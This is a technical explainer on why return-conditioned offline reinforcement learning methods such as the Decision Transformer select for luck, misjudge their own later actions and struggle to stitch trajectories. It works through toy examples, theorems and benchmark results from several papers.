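The random agent averaged −2.17. With a target of 1, the agent does considerably better than that but still averages less than the 1 point it could have got for certain. With a target of 5, the highest return in the log, it does worse than the random agent. It then behaves exactly as it would with a target of −15, because only the large gamble ever produced either return.

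### Why more data and larger models do not help

With 300 million plays instead of 300, the share of gambles among the plays that earned 1 would settle closer to a third. A larger network would reproduce that third more accurately, since any other output would increase its training loss. The prediction is correct, and the mistake is using it to choose an action. This error differs from the one in offline Q-learning, where the network overestimates the value of actions missing from the log, and adding records of those actions would correct it.

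Paster and colleagues checked this on a version of the puzzle game 2048. They trained return-conditioned agents on between 5 and 100 per cent of a five-million-step log, and more data did not improve performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the problem as a fundamental limitation of the Decision Transformer and notes that it persists with infinite data.

The factors in a trajectory's probability show where the error enters. Conditioning on a return R changes the environment's factors as well as the policy's:

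p(trajectory | R) = p(s₀ | R) × π(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, R) × π(a₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, R) × …

The ford was clear in every run where the robot got a return of 9, so P(clear | risky road, R = 9) is 1. A return-conditioned model copies the π factors from these runs. But when the robot sets out, the ford is clear with its usual probability of ½. Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a policy that imitates the actions in successful runs "cannot re-create the luck".

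Selecting runs by their return thus in effect trains the model as if the small gamble always succeeded. Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a target only if knowing the target doesn't help predict the environment's next state from the history so far. A target of 1 point, which the safe play always earns, would meet this condition if the log contained only safe plays. If the log also contains small gambles that can earn 1, the target carries information about how those gambles turned out.

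Researchers had already found the same error in an older approach called control as inference, which treats good behaviour as an observed event and infers the actions that would explain it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes the method's risk-seeking behaviour to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the environment's transitions, subject to a penalty, as well as its own actions. A dangerous action would be sensible if the agent could also prevent the rare disasters. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. Both papers correct the error by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy change. The Decision Transformer, published three years later, does not impose this constraint.

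### How the Trajectory Transformer makes the same mistake

The Trajectory Transformer can fail too, even though it needs no target return and predicts the environment's responses explicitly. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a five-state example. The agent starts in one state and picks one of two actions, each of which leads to one of two final states with equal probability.

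| Action | Rewards in the two possible final states | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 or −10 | 0 |
| Second | 6 or 4 | 5 |

The second action has higher average and worst-case returns. The log again comes from an agent that chose at random. Given a target return of 10, the highest in the log, the Decision Transformer always picks the first action, because the second never earned 10.

For the Trajectory Transformer, assume that the model has learned all four outcomes and their probabilities perfectly. Beam search ranks whole predicted transitions, including the next state, and not actions alone. The transition that consists of the first action and a reward of 10 comes out on top, so the agent takes the first action. In effect, the search computes

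max over a and s′ of r(s′)

when the highest expected return requires

max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

The search maximises over the next state as though the agent could choose it. A planner for a deterministic environment can do this safely, because each action leads to only one next state.

Searching over more predictions can make the problem worse. Suppose only 1 crossing in 100 succeeded at the robot's ford, and a program drew 256 independent predictions for the risky road. There would be about a 92 per cent chance that at least one predicted success, and a program that ranked predictions by reward would rank that prediction first.

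Janner and colleagues limited the search to the most likely next state for each action, which excludes rare lucky outcomes but still doesn't average over the possible outcomes. If the first action gave a return of 10 in 51 per cent of cases and −10 in the rest, the restricted search would treat the 10 as certain and still choose that action, whose average return is 0.2. If the percentages were reversed, it would choose the second action, so a change of two percentage points in the odds would reverse the choice.

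### The choice of target

A developer who knows about the problem can set a lower target return. In the five-state example, a target of 4 or 6 always leads to the second action. Conditioning on 5, that action's average return, would be undefined because no run had a return of exactly 5. A lower target also works in one of the examples from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that one action always returns 0.9 and another returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A target of 1 always leads to the second action, for an average return of 0.1, while a target of 0.9 leads to the first.

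In these examples, a single return identifies the good action. More often, the best achievable return depends on luck, and then a modest target has a drawback. Villaflor and colleagues measured this drawback in a toy driving task where one car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. In half of the trials, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, stops just before the 70-metre mark, and then moves on. In the other half, it immediately accelerates to top speed and stays there. The following car can't know in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 points for a crash. The log holds about 100,000 steps from controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive, including some that crashed.

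| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the log as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, mean return of the best logged controller as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, standard search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
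| Best controller in the log | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the Decision Transformer drove as if the leading car would not brake, and crashed every time it did. With the moderate target it never crashed, but it failed to take full advantage of a clear road. A likely reason, given the formula, is that the best controller's mean return of about 79 combines slower trips behind a braking car with faster ones behind an accelerating car. A logged driver who earned 79 behind an accelerating car had probably been timid, and the model imitates that driver.

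Tuning the target return by hand gave the best result for the Decision Transformer, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value quite arbitrary and expected it to be much harder to find in more complex environments. Tuning also requires test runs in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The Trajectory Transformer had a similar problem. Its standard search settings hardly improved on behavior cloning, and its aggressive settings sometimes selected a predicted future in which both cars kept going at full speed.

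The same team's results from CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, are less clear. On routes through a town absent from the training data, the Decision Transformer with the highest target return completed 92.0 per cent of trips successfully, against 95.3 per cent for behaviour cloning. The Decision Transformer's results varied by about seven points between training runs, so this gap could be noise. On a harder set of routes, the highest target had an overall driving score of 63.4, against 51.7 for cloning, and a tuned target scored 70.4, the best of any method tested. So conditioning on an overly optimistic return can still work better than copying the whole log.

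Asking for "at least" a certain return instead of an exact one doesn't remove the problem either. Russo gives an example with 100 actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action averages 0.9, and its rewards are rarely far from that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chooses all 100 equally often, and the new policy imitates the plays whose reward exceeded a threshold.

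At a threshold of 0.8, the special action succeeds about 92 per cent of the time and a typical other action about 30 per cent, so the special action's share of choices rises from 1 per cent to about 3. At a threshold of 0.99, the special action succeeds only about 1.5 per cent of the time and a typical volatile action about 6 per cent. The special action's share then falls well below 1 per cent, and the new policy is worse than choosing at random. Raising the threshold helps as long as it separates good actions from mediocre ones, but past some point it selects for volatility.

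### A case in which no target works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also describe a task in which every possible target return leads to a poor policy. The task has two actions, and the return is either 0 or 1. For a small number ε, the good action yields a return of 1 with probability 1 − ε, and the bad action does so with probability ε. The agent that generated the data took the good action with probability only ε.

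If ε is 0.1, then 1,000 logged runs contain about 100 good actions, of which 90 paid 1. They also contain about 900 bad actions, and 90 of those paid 1 as well. Exactly half of the successes came from the bad action. In the formula, a target of 1 gives the good action a probability of

ε(1 − ε) / [ε(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)ε] = ½

The resulting policy has an average return of 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other possible return, is worse because the policy then takes the good action about 1 per cent of the time and averages 0.11.

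Because of the factor β(a | s), a bad action can be likely given a high return if it is common in the log, even though it rarely succeeds. Estimating each action's value divides out how often the agent took it. The same 1,000 runs would then give averages of 0.9 and 0.1, which clearly identify the better action.

Conditioning on success was still a large improvement over the logged agent, which averaged 0.18. But the conditioned policy gets no closer to the best one as the environment becomes more predictable. When ε is 0.01, the good action succeeds 99 per cent of the time, yet the policy still takes it only half the time. Successes also become rarer in the log as ε shrinks, so a guarantee for nearly deterministic environments must require the target return to be reasonably common.

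### Return conditioning on three stochastic tasks

The examples so far mostly assume perfect learning. To see how trained networks behave, Paster and colleagues built three stochastic tasks, each with its own log, and compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL).

The first task was the gambling example, with 100,000 random plays.

The second was the board game Connect Four. The opponent played perfectly, except that it sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column when its best move was there. The agent moved first, so it could always force a win by playing perfectly. It could also win quickly by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column, but only if the opponent failed to block, which had a probability of 20 per cent. Half of the log's one million steps came from a nearly perfect player that made occasional random moves, and half came from a player that used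 only the rightmost column. A win by either method earned 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

The third was the shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges equal tiles to make larger ones and a new tile appears at random after every move. The agent earned 1 point for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The log mixed five million steps of random play and play by an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

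The highest possible average is 1 on each task. The scores below are the best each method achieved, with the target tuned for return conditioning. Numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.61 (0.05) |
| 2048 | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |

The gambling result agrees with the formula, whose maximum of −0.17 is well within the spread of the three runs. CQL solved the task because it estimates the average payoff of each action. On 2048, return conditioning lost by a smaller margin. Runs that reached 128 came from both the skilled player and lucky random play, and a target of 1 does not distinguish between them.

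On Connect Four, return conditioning did better than CQL, which shows that a value-based method can also have trouble with a long stochastic game. That lead is uncertain, however, because the text of the paper gives the return-conditioned agent an average of no more than 0.2, equivalent to winning about 60 per cent of games, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. Either figure would put return conditioning well behind CQL. Paster and colleagues explain on the project's web page that the agent sometimes wrongly relied on the opponent to make a mistake. Their fix, ESPER, which conditions on an estimated average return, scored 0.99.

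A weak opponent can act as luck in other games too. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) repeated the gambling task with an adversary that chose the outcome of each gamble. The adversary chose at random during data collection but always picked the worst outcome in the test. Given a target return of 1, the Decision Transformer again failed to reach it consistently, and it did even worse as the target approached 5. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) also warns that a high logged return may reflect a weak opponent.

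### Why the standard benchmarks hid the problem

The 2021 results gave little sign of this problem. Paster and colleagues point out that the simulated robots in D4RL and the Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. In a deterministic environment, if a logged run earned a return of 100, repeating its actions from the same starting point will earn 100 again. No return in the log depends on luck in the environment, so asking for the highest one cannot lead the agent into a bad gamble of this kind.

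Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns closely matched target returns on some of these tasks, which suggested that a developer could simply state the return they wanted. In the gambling task, however, the achieved return had little relation to the target. Chen and colleagues recognised that chance might need separate treatment, and suggested that models for stochastic settings could condition on a distribution of returns instead of a single number.

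Many practical tasks are much less predictable than the benchmarks. Paster and colleagues mention holding a conversation, driving a car and navigating an unknown environment. Some of the randomness comes only from what the agent cannot observe, such as another driver's intentions, but that is enough to make conditioning on a high return select for luck.

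## When imitating successful trajectories does improve behaviour

Return conditioning did well on the simulated robots of 2021 and badly on the gambling task. Two theoretical results explain much of the difference. The first limits how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target when the environment is nearly deterministic. The second, which also applies to random environments, is that a policy imitating successful runs succeeds at least as often as the policy that produced them. Luck causes problems when the developer defines success as something other than a high average return.

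### A guarantee for nearly deterministic environments

Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so no return can exceed H. They assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. From every starting state, at least a share α of the logged runs earn exactly the target return.
2. Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
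3. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target, as the Decision Transformer does.

Writing f(s₁) for the target from the starting state s₁, and J(π_f) for the average return of the resulting policy, the theorem states that

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The left side is the average shortfall, the target return minus the return the policy gets. On the right, ε is the chance of an accident at any one step. One factor of H comes from the H steps at which an accident can happen, and the other from the fact that a single accident can lower the return by up to H points. The 2 accounts for accidents while the new policy is acting.

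The term 1/α reflects selection, since luck can explain a larger share of the runs that earn the target when fewer runs earn it. Suppose lucky accidents occur in 1 run in 1,000. If half of all runs earn the target, accidents can explain at most 1 in 500 of those runs. If only 1 run in 1,000 earns the target, accidents could explain all of them, in which case a policy that copied those runs would need the same luck to earn the target again.

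With 10 steps, an ε of 0.0001 and an α of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.0001 × 12 × 100 = 0.12 points out of a possible 10. If α falls to 0.001, the limit rises to about 10 points, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The same term explains why no target works in the task where a good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε but the logged agent takes it only with probability ε. With a target of 1, the share of runs that earn the target is α = 2ε(1 − ε). The theorem's bound on the shortfall is 0.76 when ε is 0.1 and 0.53 when ε is 0.01, while the true shortfall is 0.5 in both cases. Accidents and successes become rarer at the same rate as ε falls, so ε/α stays near one half.

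If the environment is exactly deterministic, ε is zero and the shortfall disappears, however small α is. Conditioning on a return normally changes the environment's factors in a trajectory's probability as well as the policy's. In a deterministic environment those factors are all 1, and knowing the return can't change them. The conditioned policy then produces each sequence of actions with probability

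(probability under the behaviour policy) / (share of runs that earned the target)

if the sequence earns the target, and with probability zero otherwise. It acts as if someone had deleted every other run from the log. If the delivery robot's ford never flooded, a target of 9 would send it down the risky road, and it would earn 9 every time.

In a deterministic environment, the conditioned policy is optimal if the target equals the highest achievable return from each starting state and some share of the logged runs achieved it. If the environment is only nearly deterministic, the gap to the best policy is at most ε(1/α + 3)H² for a suitably chosen target. The developer still has to know that target, whereas Q-learning doesn't need one, and its guarantee also covers stochastic environments.

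### Good runs still have to be in the log

The corollary assumes unlimited data, so it requires only that α be above zero. If α is small, a real log may contain no runs worth copying.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example where this requirement is practically impossible to meet. After a good first move, the agent can earn 1 point per step, but the logged agent takes the rewarding action only a tenth of the time. After a bad first move, it can earn only half a point per step but takes the rewarding action half the time. Earning 3 points takes three rewarding actions after the good move (probability 0.1³ = 0.001) or six after the bad move (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). A target of 3 therefore favours the bad move by about 16 to 1.

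A return identifies the good move only if it is above H/2, because half a point on each of H steps can't add up to more than that. In a 20-step task, fewer than one logged run in 20 billion earns any particular return that high. Dynamic programming needs only some examples of each action in each state.

A simulated experiment produced the same difficulty. A random walk biased towards the top right moved a point around a plane with a goal region in the centre. Each step in the goal earned 1 point, and each step in a ring around it lost 1 point. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve one. With a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal instead, the same methods did well, though implicit Q-learning still did better.

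If the log contains the best route only in pieces, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The team tested this with a log in which some runs started at the bottom of the plane and moved upwards, while others started at the left and went to the goal. A simple return-conditioned network that saw only the current state nearly matched the dynamic programming methods. It followed the usual upward path until it reached states where conditioning on the target return led it to the goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because every logged history that began at the bottom had continued to the top. Adding runs that went from the bottom to the right made the simple network fail too, so its earlier success had depended on the usual behaviour leading it to states from which some logged runs reached the goal.

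Return conditioning does best relative to dynamic programming when the log is small but high-quality. On 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, the Decision Transformer beat both dynamic programming methods tested. Dynamic programming's results improved on a log of 5,000 expert runs. Cloning only the best runs has nearly the same theoretical guarantee as return conditioning, with the return cut-off for selecting runs in place of the target return, but it discards anything useful about the task that could be learned from the weaker runs.

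### Why imitating success does not lower the success rate

Russo drops the requirement of near-determinism and asks a more modest question: does the new policy improve on the old one? Each run ends in success or failure, and the new policy imitates the actions taken in successful runs. This is *success conditioning*. Let V(s) be the logged agent's probability of success from state s, and Q(s, a) its probability of success after taking action a there. Bayes' rule gives the new policy as

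π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where β is again the behaviour policy. An action that succeeds 20 per cent more often than the state's average becomes 20 per cent more likely. A lucky success counts as much as any other, but an action that relies on luck produces fewer successes each time the agent tries it, and Q(s, a) takes account of that.

The new policy shifts probability only towards actions with above-average success, so using it for one step and the old policy afterwards can't lower the chance of success. Repeating the argument at every later step shows that using the new policy throughout can't lower it either. This guarantee assumes exact conditioning, which a network trained on a finite log only approximates.

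Russo also identifies the optimisation problem that this procedure solves. It belongs to the family of *trust-region* problems, which look for the best new policy within a limited distance of the old one. The restriction exists because estimates based on the old policy's runs become unreliable when the new policy behaves very differently. Success conditioning maximises

Σ d(s) × A(s, π)

subject to

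Σ d₊(s) × χ²(s, π) ≤ Σ d₊(s) × I(s)

Here A(s, π) is the average advantage of the new policy's actions at state s, measured under the old policy. The weight d(s) is the expected number of visits to s in a logged run, and d₊(s) is the expected number in a successful one. The distance between the policies is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(s, π) = Σ over actions of [π(a | s) − β(a | s)]² / β(a | s)

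The chi-squared divergence divides by the old policy's probability for each action, so limiting it tightly restricts how much probability the new policy can add to an action that the old policy rarely took. If the limit at one state is 1 and the old policy took an action once in 10,000 times, the new policy can take it about 1 per cent of the time. The same limit on one form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some other policy-improvement methods use, would allow about 15 per cent. The chi-squared limit restricts dropping actions less than adding rare ones, and it allows a policy to settle on a single action if the old policy took it often.

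In most trust-region methods, the developer sets the maximum distance. Here the data set it, through the quantity I(s), which Russo calls *action-influence*:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a))²

with actions drawn from the behaviour policy. Action-influence is high if the agent's choice at that state makes a large difference to its chance of success, relative to the average chance. It is zero if all the actions it takes are equally good, or if it always takes the same one.

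At every state, three quantities are exactly equal:

A(s, π₊) / V(s) = χ²(s, π₊) = I(s)

The relative advantage of the new policy, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are equal. Each action's probability changes by the fraction A(s, a)/V(s), where A(s, a) is the action's advantage. The chi-squared divergence, which measures the size of the policy change, is the average square of that fraction under the old policy, and so is the action-influence. The relative advantage is the average of the fraction itself under the new policy, which multiplies each action's old probability by 1 + A(s, a)/V(s). Advantages average to zero under the old policy, so only the squared term remains. That term can't be negative, which also shows that the new policy does no harm.

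Russo illustrates the weakness of the method with a single choice between two actions. One succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the logged agent chooses each half the time. Its overall success rate is 0.5. Among the successes, the better action accounts for 50.5 per cent, so the new policy takes it 50.5 per cent of the time. The new success rate is

0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

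Success conditioning raises the probability of success by 0.00005, from 0.5 to 0.50005. The best policy always takes the better action and succeeds with probability 0.505, so success conditioning closes 1 per cent of the gap. Action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the improvement as a fraction of the original 0.5.

In the task where the logged agent takes the good action only a tenth of the time, the same calculation gives an action-influence of 1.78. This equals the relative improvement from success conditioning, which raises the success rate from 0.18 to 0.5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the same success-conditioned policy to show how far return conditioning can fall short of the best policy.

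A developer can also use the identity as a check that requires no new trials, by comparing the old and new policies' action probabilities along successful runs. If the probabilities barely differ, exact conditioning can't have improved performance much, at least to a first approximation that ignores changes in which states the agent visits.

### Graded returns and thresholds

The delivery robot example is consistent with Russo's result, because "success" with a target of 9 means a return of exactly 9. Conditioning on that target raised the robot's success rate from a quarter of its trips to half, as the theory permits, even though its average return fell from 4 to 2.

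A developer who cares about average return needs success labels that reflect it. Russo proposes rescaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and randomly labelling each run once. A run with a rescaled return of 0.8 is labelled a success with probability 0.8. The labels are *faithful* to the original goal because the overall probability of success equals the average rescaled return, so a policy that raises one raises the other. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove a matching result for rewards that arrive throughout a run, using each action's expected return directly instead of random labels.

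A threshold, such as "the return was above 0.8", replaces the goal with a proxy. It treats a return of 0.81 the same as a return of 1, and a return of 0.79 the same as 0. Imitating the runs that pass will make passing more likely, but the average return may go either way. The effect on the true goal, compared with that of faithful labels, is

√(proxy's action-influence / faithful action-influence) × alignment

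where alignment is the correlation, across actions, between their advantages under the proxy and under the true goal. A threshold helps if it separates the actions much more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order.

The gambling task shows both effects. The large gamble pays 5 or −15, the small one pays 1 or −6, and the safe action always pays 1. To make faithful labels, rescale the payoffs so that −15 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. A payoff of 1 becomes 0.8, and −6 becomes 0.45. The large gamble then succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the small one 62.5 per cent and the safe action 80 per cent. Applying Russo's formulas to a log of random choices gives these results:

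| What counts as success | Large gamble | Small gamble | Safe action | Action-influence | Alignment | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | – | −2.17 |
| Faithful label | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1 | −1.69 |
| Payoff of at least −6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.81 | −1.60 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.91 | −1.38 |
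| Payoff of at least 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.81 | −5 |

Faithful labels improve the average, but only slightly. A threshold of 1 does better because the safe action always passes and each gamble passes only half the time. At a threshold of 5, action-influence is highest, so the policy changes most, but the alignment is negative and the change goes in the wrong direction. (A target of exactly 1 averages −0.17, better than any row here, because it also excludes the large gamble's wins.)

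The small gain from faithful labels depends partly on the scale. If the developer had allowed for returns as low as −95, the three actions would succeed 90, 92.5 and 96 per cent of the time. Those rates are so similar that the average return would rise only from −2.17 to −2.10.

Russo's example with 100 actions, one good and 99 volatile, follows the same pattern. Choosing at random gives an average reward of 0.504. Faithful labels raise this to about 0.507 and a threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 0.512, but a threshold of 0.99 lowers it to about 0.501. The changes are small because only one action in 100 is good, but the gain at 0.8 is more than twice the gain from faithful labels. Russo finds that a range of moderate to high thresholds beats faithful labels, but a developer who doesn't know the reward distributions would struggle to tell where that range ends.

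### Text generation, conversations and tools

Text generation by language models is an important case in which the environment is deterministic. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token appended. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness then lies in the policy. A model may produce different answers to the same prompt, but only because it samples different tokens.

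If a fixed rule grades the finished text, for example by checking a numerical answer, the reward is deterministic too. A common way to train language models is to sample many answers, keep those that pass and train on them. If the model has any chance of answering a prompt correctly, conditioning exactly on success would make all its answers to that prompt correct. The reward is random if the grader might pass a text on one occasion and fail the same text on another.

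Determinism also makes the training loss a better guide to performance. Russo shows that the success rates of the trained policy and the exact one differ by at most

√(M × Δ / 2)

Here Δ is the trained model's loss on successful runs minus the lowest achievable loss. M is large if the exact policy often reaches states that successful runs rarely contained. With a target of 9, the conditioned robot meets a flooded ford on half its trips, but successful runs never include one, so the formula gives no useful limit. For plain text generation, M is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 per answer, in natural-log units, changes the success rate by at most 0.1.

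These guarantees cover only the prompts in the training distribution, but a model also has to generalise. Suppose a model that doesn't know a date guesses it correctly. Because the environment is deterministic, the same guess will be right again for that prompt, but training on it may encourage the model to guess on other prompts, where it is likely to be wrong.

Conversations add uncertainty because someone else writes part of the text. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) treats the human's reply as a random transition that the model cannot directly control. Suppose a support assistant sometimes guesses which order a customer means instead of asking. If the developer keeps only conversations solved within two messages, the training data will include the lucky guesses but not the unlucky ones. Imitating these conversations should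 make two-message solutions more common, but it may also make the assistant refund the wrong order more often.

Tool use can have the same problem. A web search may return different pages for the same query tomorrow, although a calculator returns the same result every time. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes single-turn generation as deterministic but multi-turn interaction as non-deterministic, because the environment's feedback enters the text between the model's turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) draws a similar contrast between training on single responses and training agents.

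A player can succeed by luck even when transitions are deterministic. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes deterministic transitions for tasks such as text adventure games, where "go south" from the same position always leads to the same place. But the player sees only part of the game's state. If a key is behind one of two doors and its position varies between games, a logged player who opened the right door at once may have been lucky.

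## How a conditioned model misjudges its own later actions

The return of a logged run depends partly on chance and partly on the logged agent's later actions. A return-conditioned model learns its first action from those returns, but it then chooses the later actions itself, often better than the logged agents did. Its first action can therefore rest on a wrong prediction of its own later actions, even in parts of the task that involve no chance.

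### The three-card game

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a three-round game. In each round, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so choosing them is the best strategy. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later. A player who opens with a diamond and later chooses a heart loses.

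Suppose the log holds 800 games by players who chose every card at random. About 400 opened with a diamond, and 100 of those played two more diamonds and won. The other 400 opened with a heart, and 200 of those won. Of the 300 wins, 100 began with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning opens with a diamond a third of the time.

After an opening diamond the model would play perfectly, because every logged win from that position continued with two more diamonds. But it chooses that opening with probability only ⅓, which reflects the random players, who won from there a quarter of the time. Overall the model wins ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔ of its games. The random players won ⅜, and a player who always chose diamonds would win every game.

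| Opening | Share of logged openings | Chance of winning if a random player continues | Chance of winning if the conditioned model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | ½ | ¼ | 1 |
| Heart | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Conditioning weights each opening by its share of the log times the random player's chance of winning. If it used the model's own chance instead, the probability of a diamond would rise from ⅓ to ⅔ and the win rate to ⅚. (The heart would keep the remaining third because conditioning makes better actions more likely without settling on the best one.)

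Douglas and colleagues call the error *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model chooses actions as if its later actions will be those of the logged agents and not its own. They measure it by how much conditioning changes the policy:

κ(π) = Σ over states s of D_KL( π(a | s, win) ‖ π(a | s) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. If κ is zero, the conditioned model behaves like the logged players, so their results are a fair guide to its own. In the card game, the divergence is only 0.06 at the first card but 0.69 at each of the next two if the first is a diamond. Conditioning greatly improves the later play, but the model's choice of first card doesn't account for that improvement.

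The effect can be stronger if the log mixes players of different skill. Suppose that in 1,000 games, 10 are by experts who play three diamonds, 490 are by beginners who open with a diamond and always slip afterwards, and 500 are by players who open with a heart. Only 10 of the 260 wins then began with a diamond. The conditioned model would open with a diamond about 4 per cent of the time, because most players who open that way are beginners, even though the model would play like an expert after that opening.

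As with luck, neither more games from the same players nor a larger network would change these figures.

### Optimism about chance and pessimism about skill

Selecting for luck makes a model overestimate how favourable the environment will be, which leads to reckless choices. With a target of 9, the delivery robot drives towards the ford as if the ford were certain to be clear. Incoherence makes a model underestimate how well it will act later, so it is overcautious and avoids openings that succeed only if several good moves follow.

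Correcting for luck can leave the second error in place or make it worse. Suppose a developer scored each opening by its average win rate in the log. Luck would no longer distort the scores, but the heart would score ½ and the diamond ¼. An agent that chose the higher-scoring opening would always open with a heart and win half its games, which is fewer than the conditioned model wins.

The diamond branch is deterministic, so the misjudgement can occur without randomness. But the harm it does in this game depends on the heart's coin toss. If an opening heart always gave half a point, only three diamonds would earn 1, and a target of 1 would produce perfect play. Exact conditioning in a deterministic environment reaches any target that the log contains. In such an environment, the logged agents' weaknesses do harm when the best return is very rare in the log or missing from it.

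### Good returns that are exponentially rare

The best return can be very rare, as in the deterministic task from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. A good first move allows 1 point per step and a bad one allows half a point, but the logged agent takes the rewarding action only 10% of the time after the good move, compared with 50% after the bad one.

A target of 3 points therefore favours the bad move by about 16 to 1. Each further point multiplies the odds by 0.5² / 0.1 = 2.5, so they reach almost 100 to 1 for 5 points and about 1,500 to 1 for 8. A higher target makes the first choice worse, although a model conditioned on that target would take the rewarding action whenever it needed to.

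Only a target above half the number of steps, H, singles out the good move, and a logged run earns such a return with a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2):

| Steps in the task | Logged runs needed, on average, for one useful example |
|---|---|
| 10 | at least 200 thousand |
| 20 | at least 20 billion |
| 30 | at least 2 quadrillion |

Every two additional steps multiply the requirement by ten. Dynamic programming avoids this because it learns from single steps. In about one logged run in 20, the rewarding action immediately follows the good first move, so a hundred runs would contain about five examples, however long the task was. The rules are the same at every step, so the algorithm can calculate from those examples what taking the action every time would earn.

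### What stitching requires

Stitching, or joining parts of different runs, covers several abilities. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) separate three of them: finding a good route that the log rarely contains in full, improving repeatedly on the logged policy, and finding a route between two states that no logged run connects. They concentrate on the last because unlimited data from the same agents would not supply the missing run.

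Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small deterministic example. One group of logged runs starts at a state S and chooses at random between two moves. One move leads to a junction, where these runs always take a bad action and earn nothing. A second group starts elsewhere, passes through the junction, takes the good action and earns 1. The best plan from S is to go to the junction and take the good action there.

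Q-learning finds this plan easily. The second group's runs show that the junction is worth 1, so the move from S to the junction is also worth 1, even though different agents took the two steps.

A return-conditioned model has no usable target at S. No run from S earned 1, so the logged distribution for that target is undefined. With a target of 0, the model picks its first move at random and then takes the bad action at the junction, since only that action earned 0. A model that sees only the current state would succeed half the time if its target were switched from 0 to 1 at the junction, but the usual procedure never makes that switch because it changes the target only by subtracting rewards. The switch would not help a Decision Transformer that sees the whole history, because every logged run that reached the junction from S went on to fail.

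This is an extreme case of incoherence. The logged agents' chance of success after the right first move is zero, however well the model could act at the junction. Plain behaviour cloning would do better here. If the groups were the same size, a clone that saw only the current state would take the good action on two thirds of its visits to the junction, and so get a return of 1 on a third of its runs from S.

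### Repairing the labels

If the logged returns understate what a good agent could earn, one remedy is to change them. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train conservative Q-learning (CQL) on the log and then use its value estimates to relabel the returns-to-go. The program works backwards through each run:

R(t − 1) = r(t − 1) + max( R(t), V(s(t)) )

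Here R is the new return-to-go, r is the reward and V is the estimated value. If the estimated value of the next state is higher than the return the logged agent went on to receive, the method uses the estimated value instead. It then trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels.

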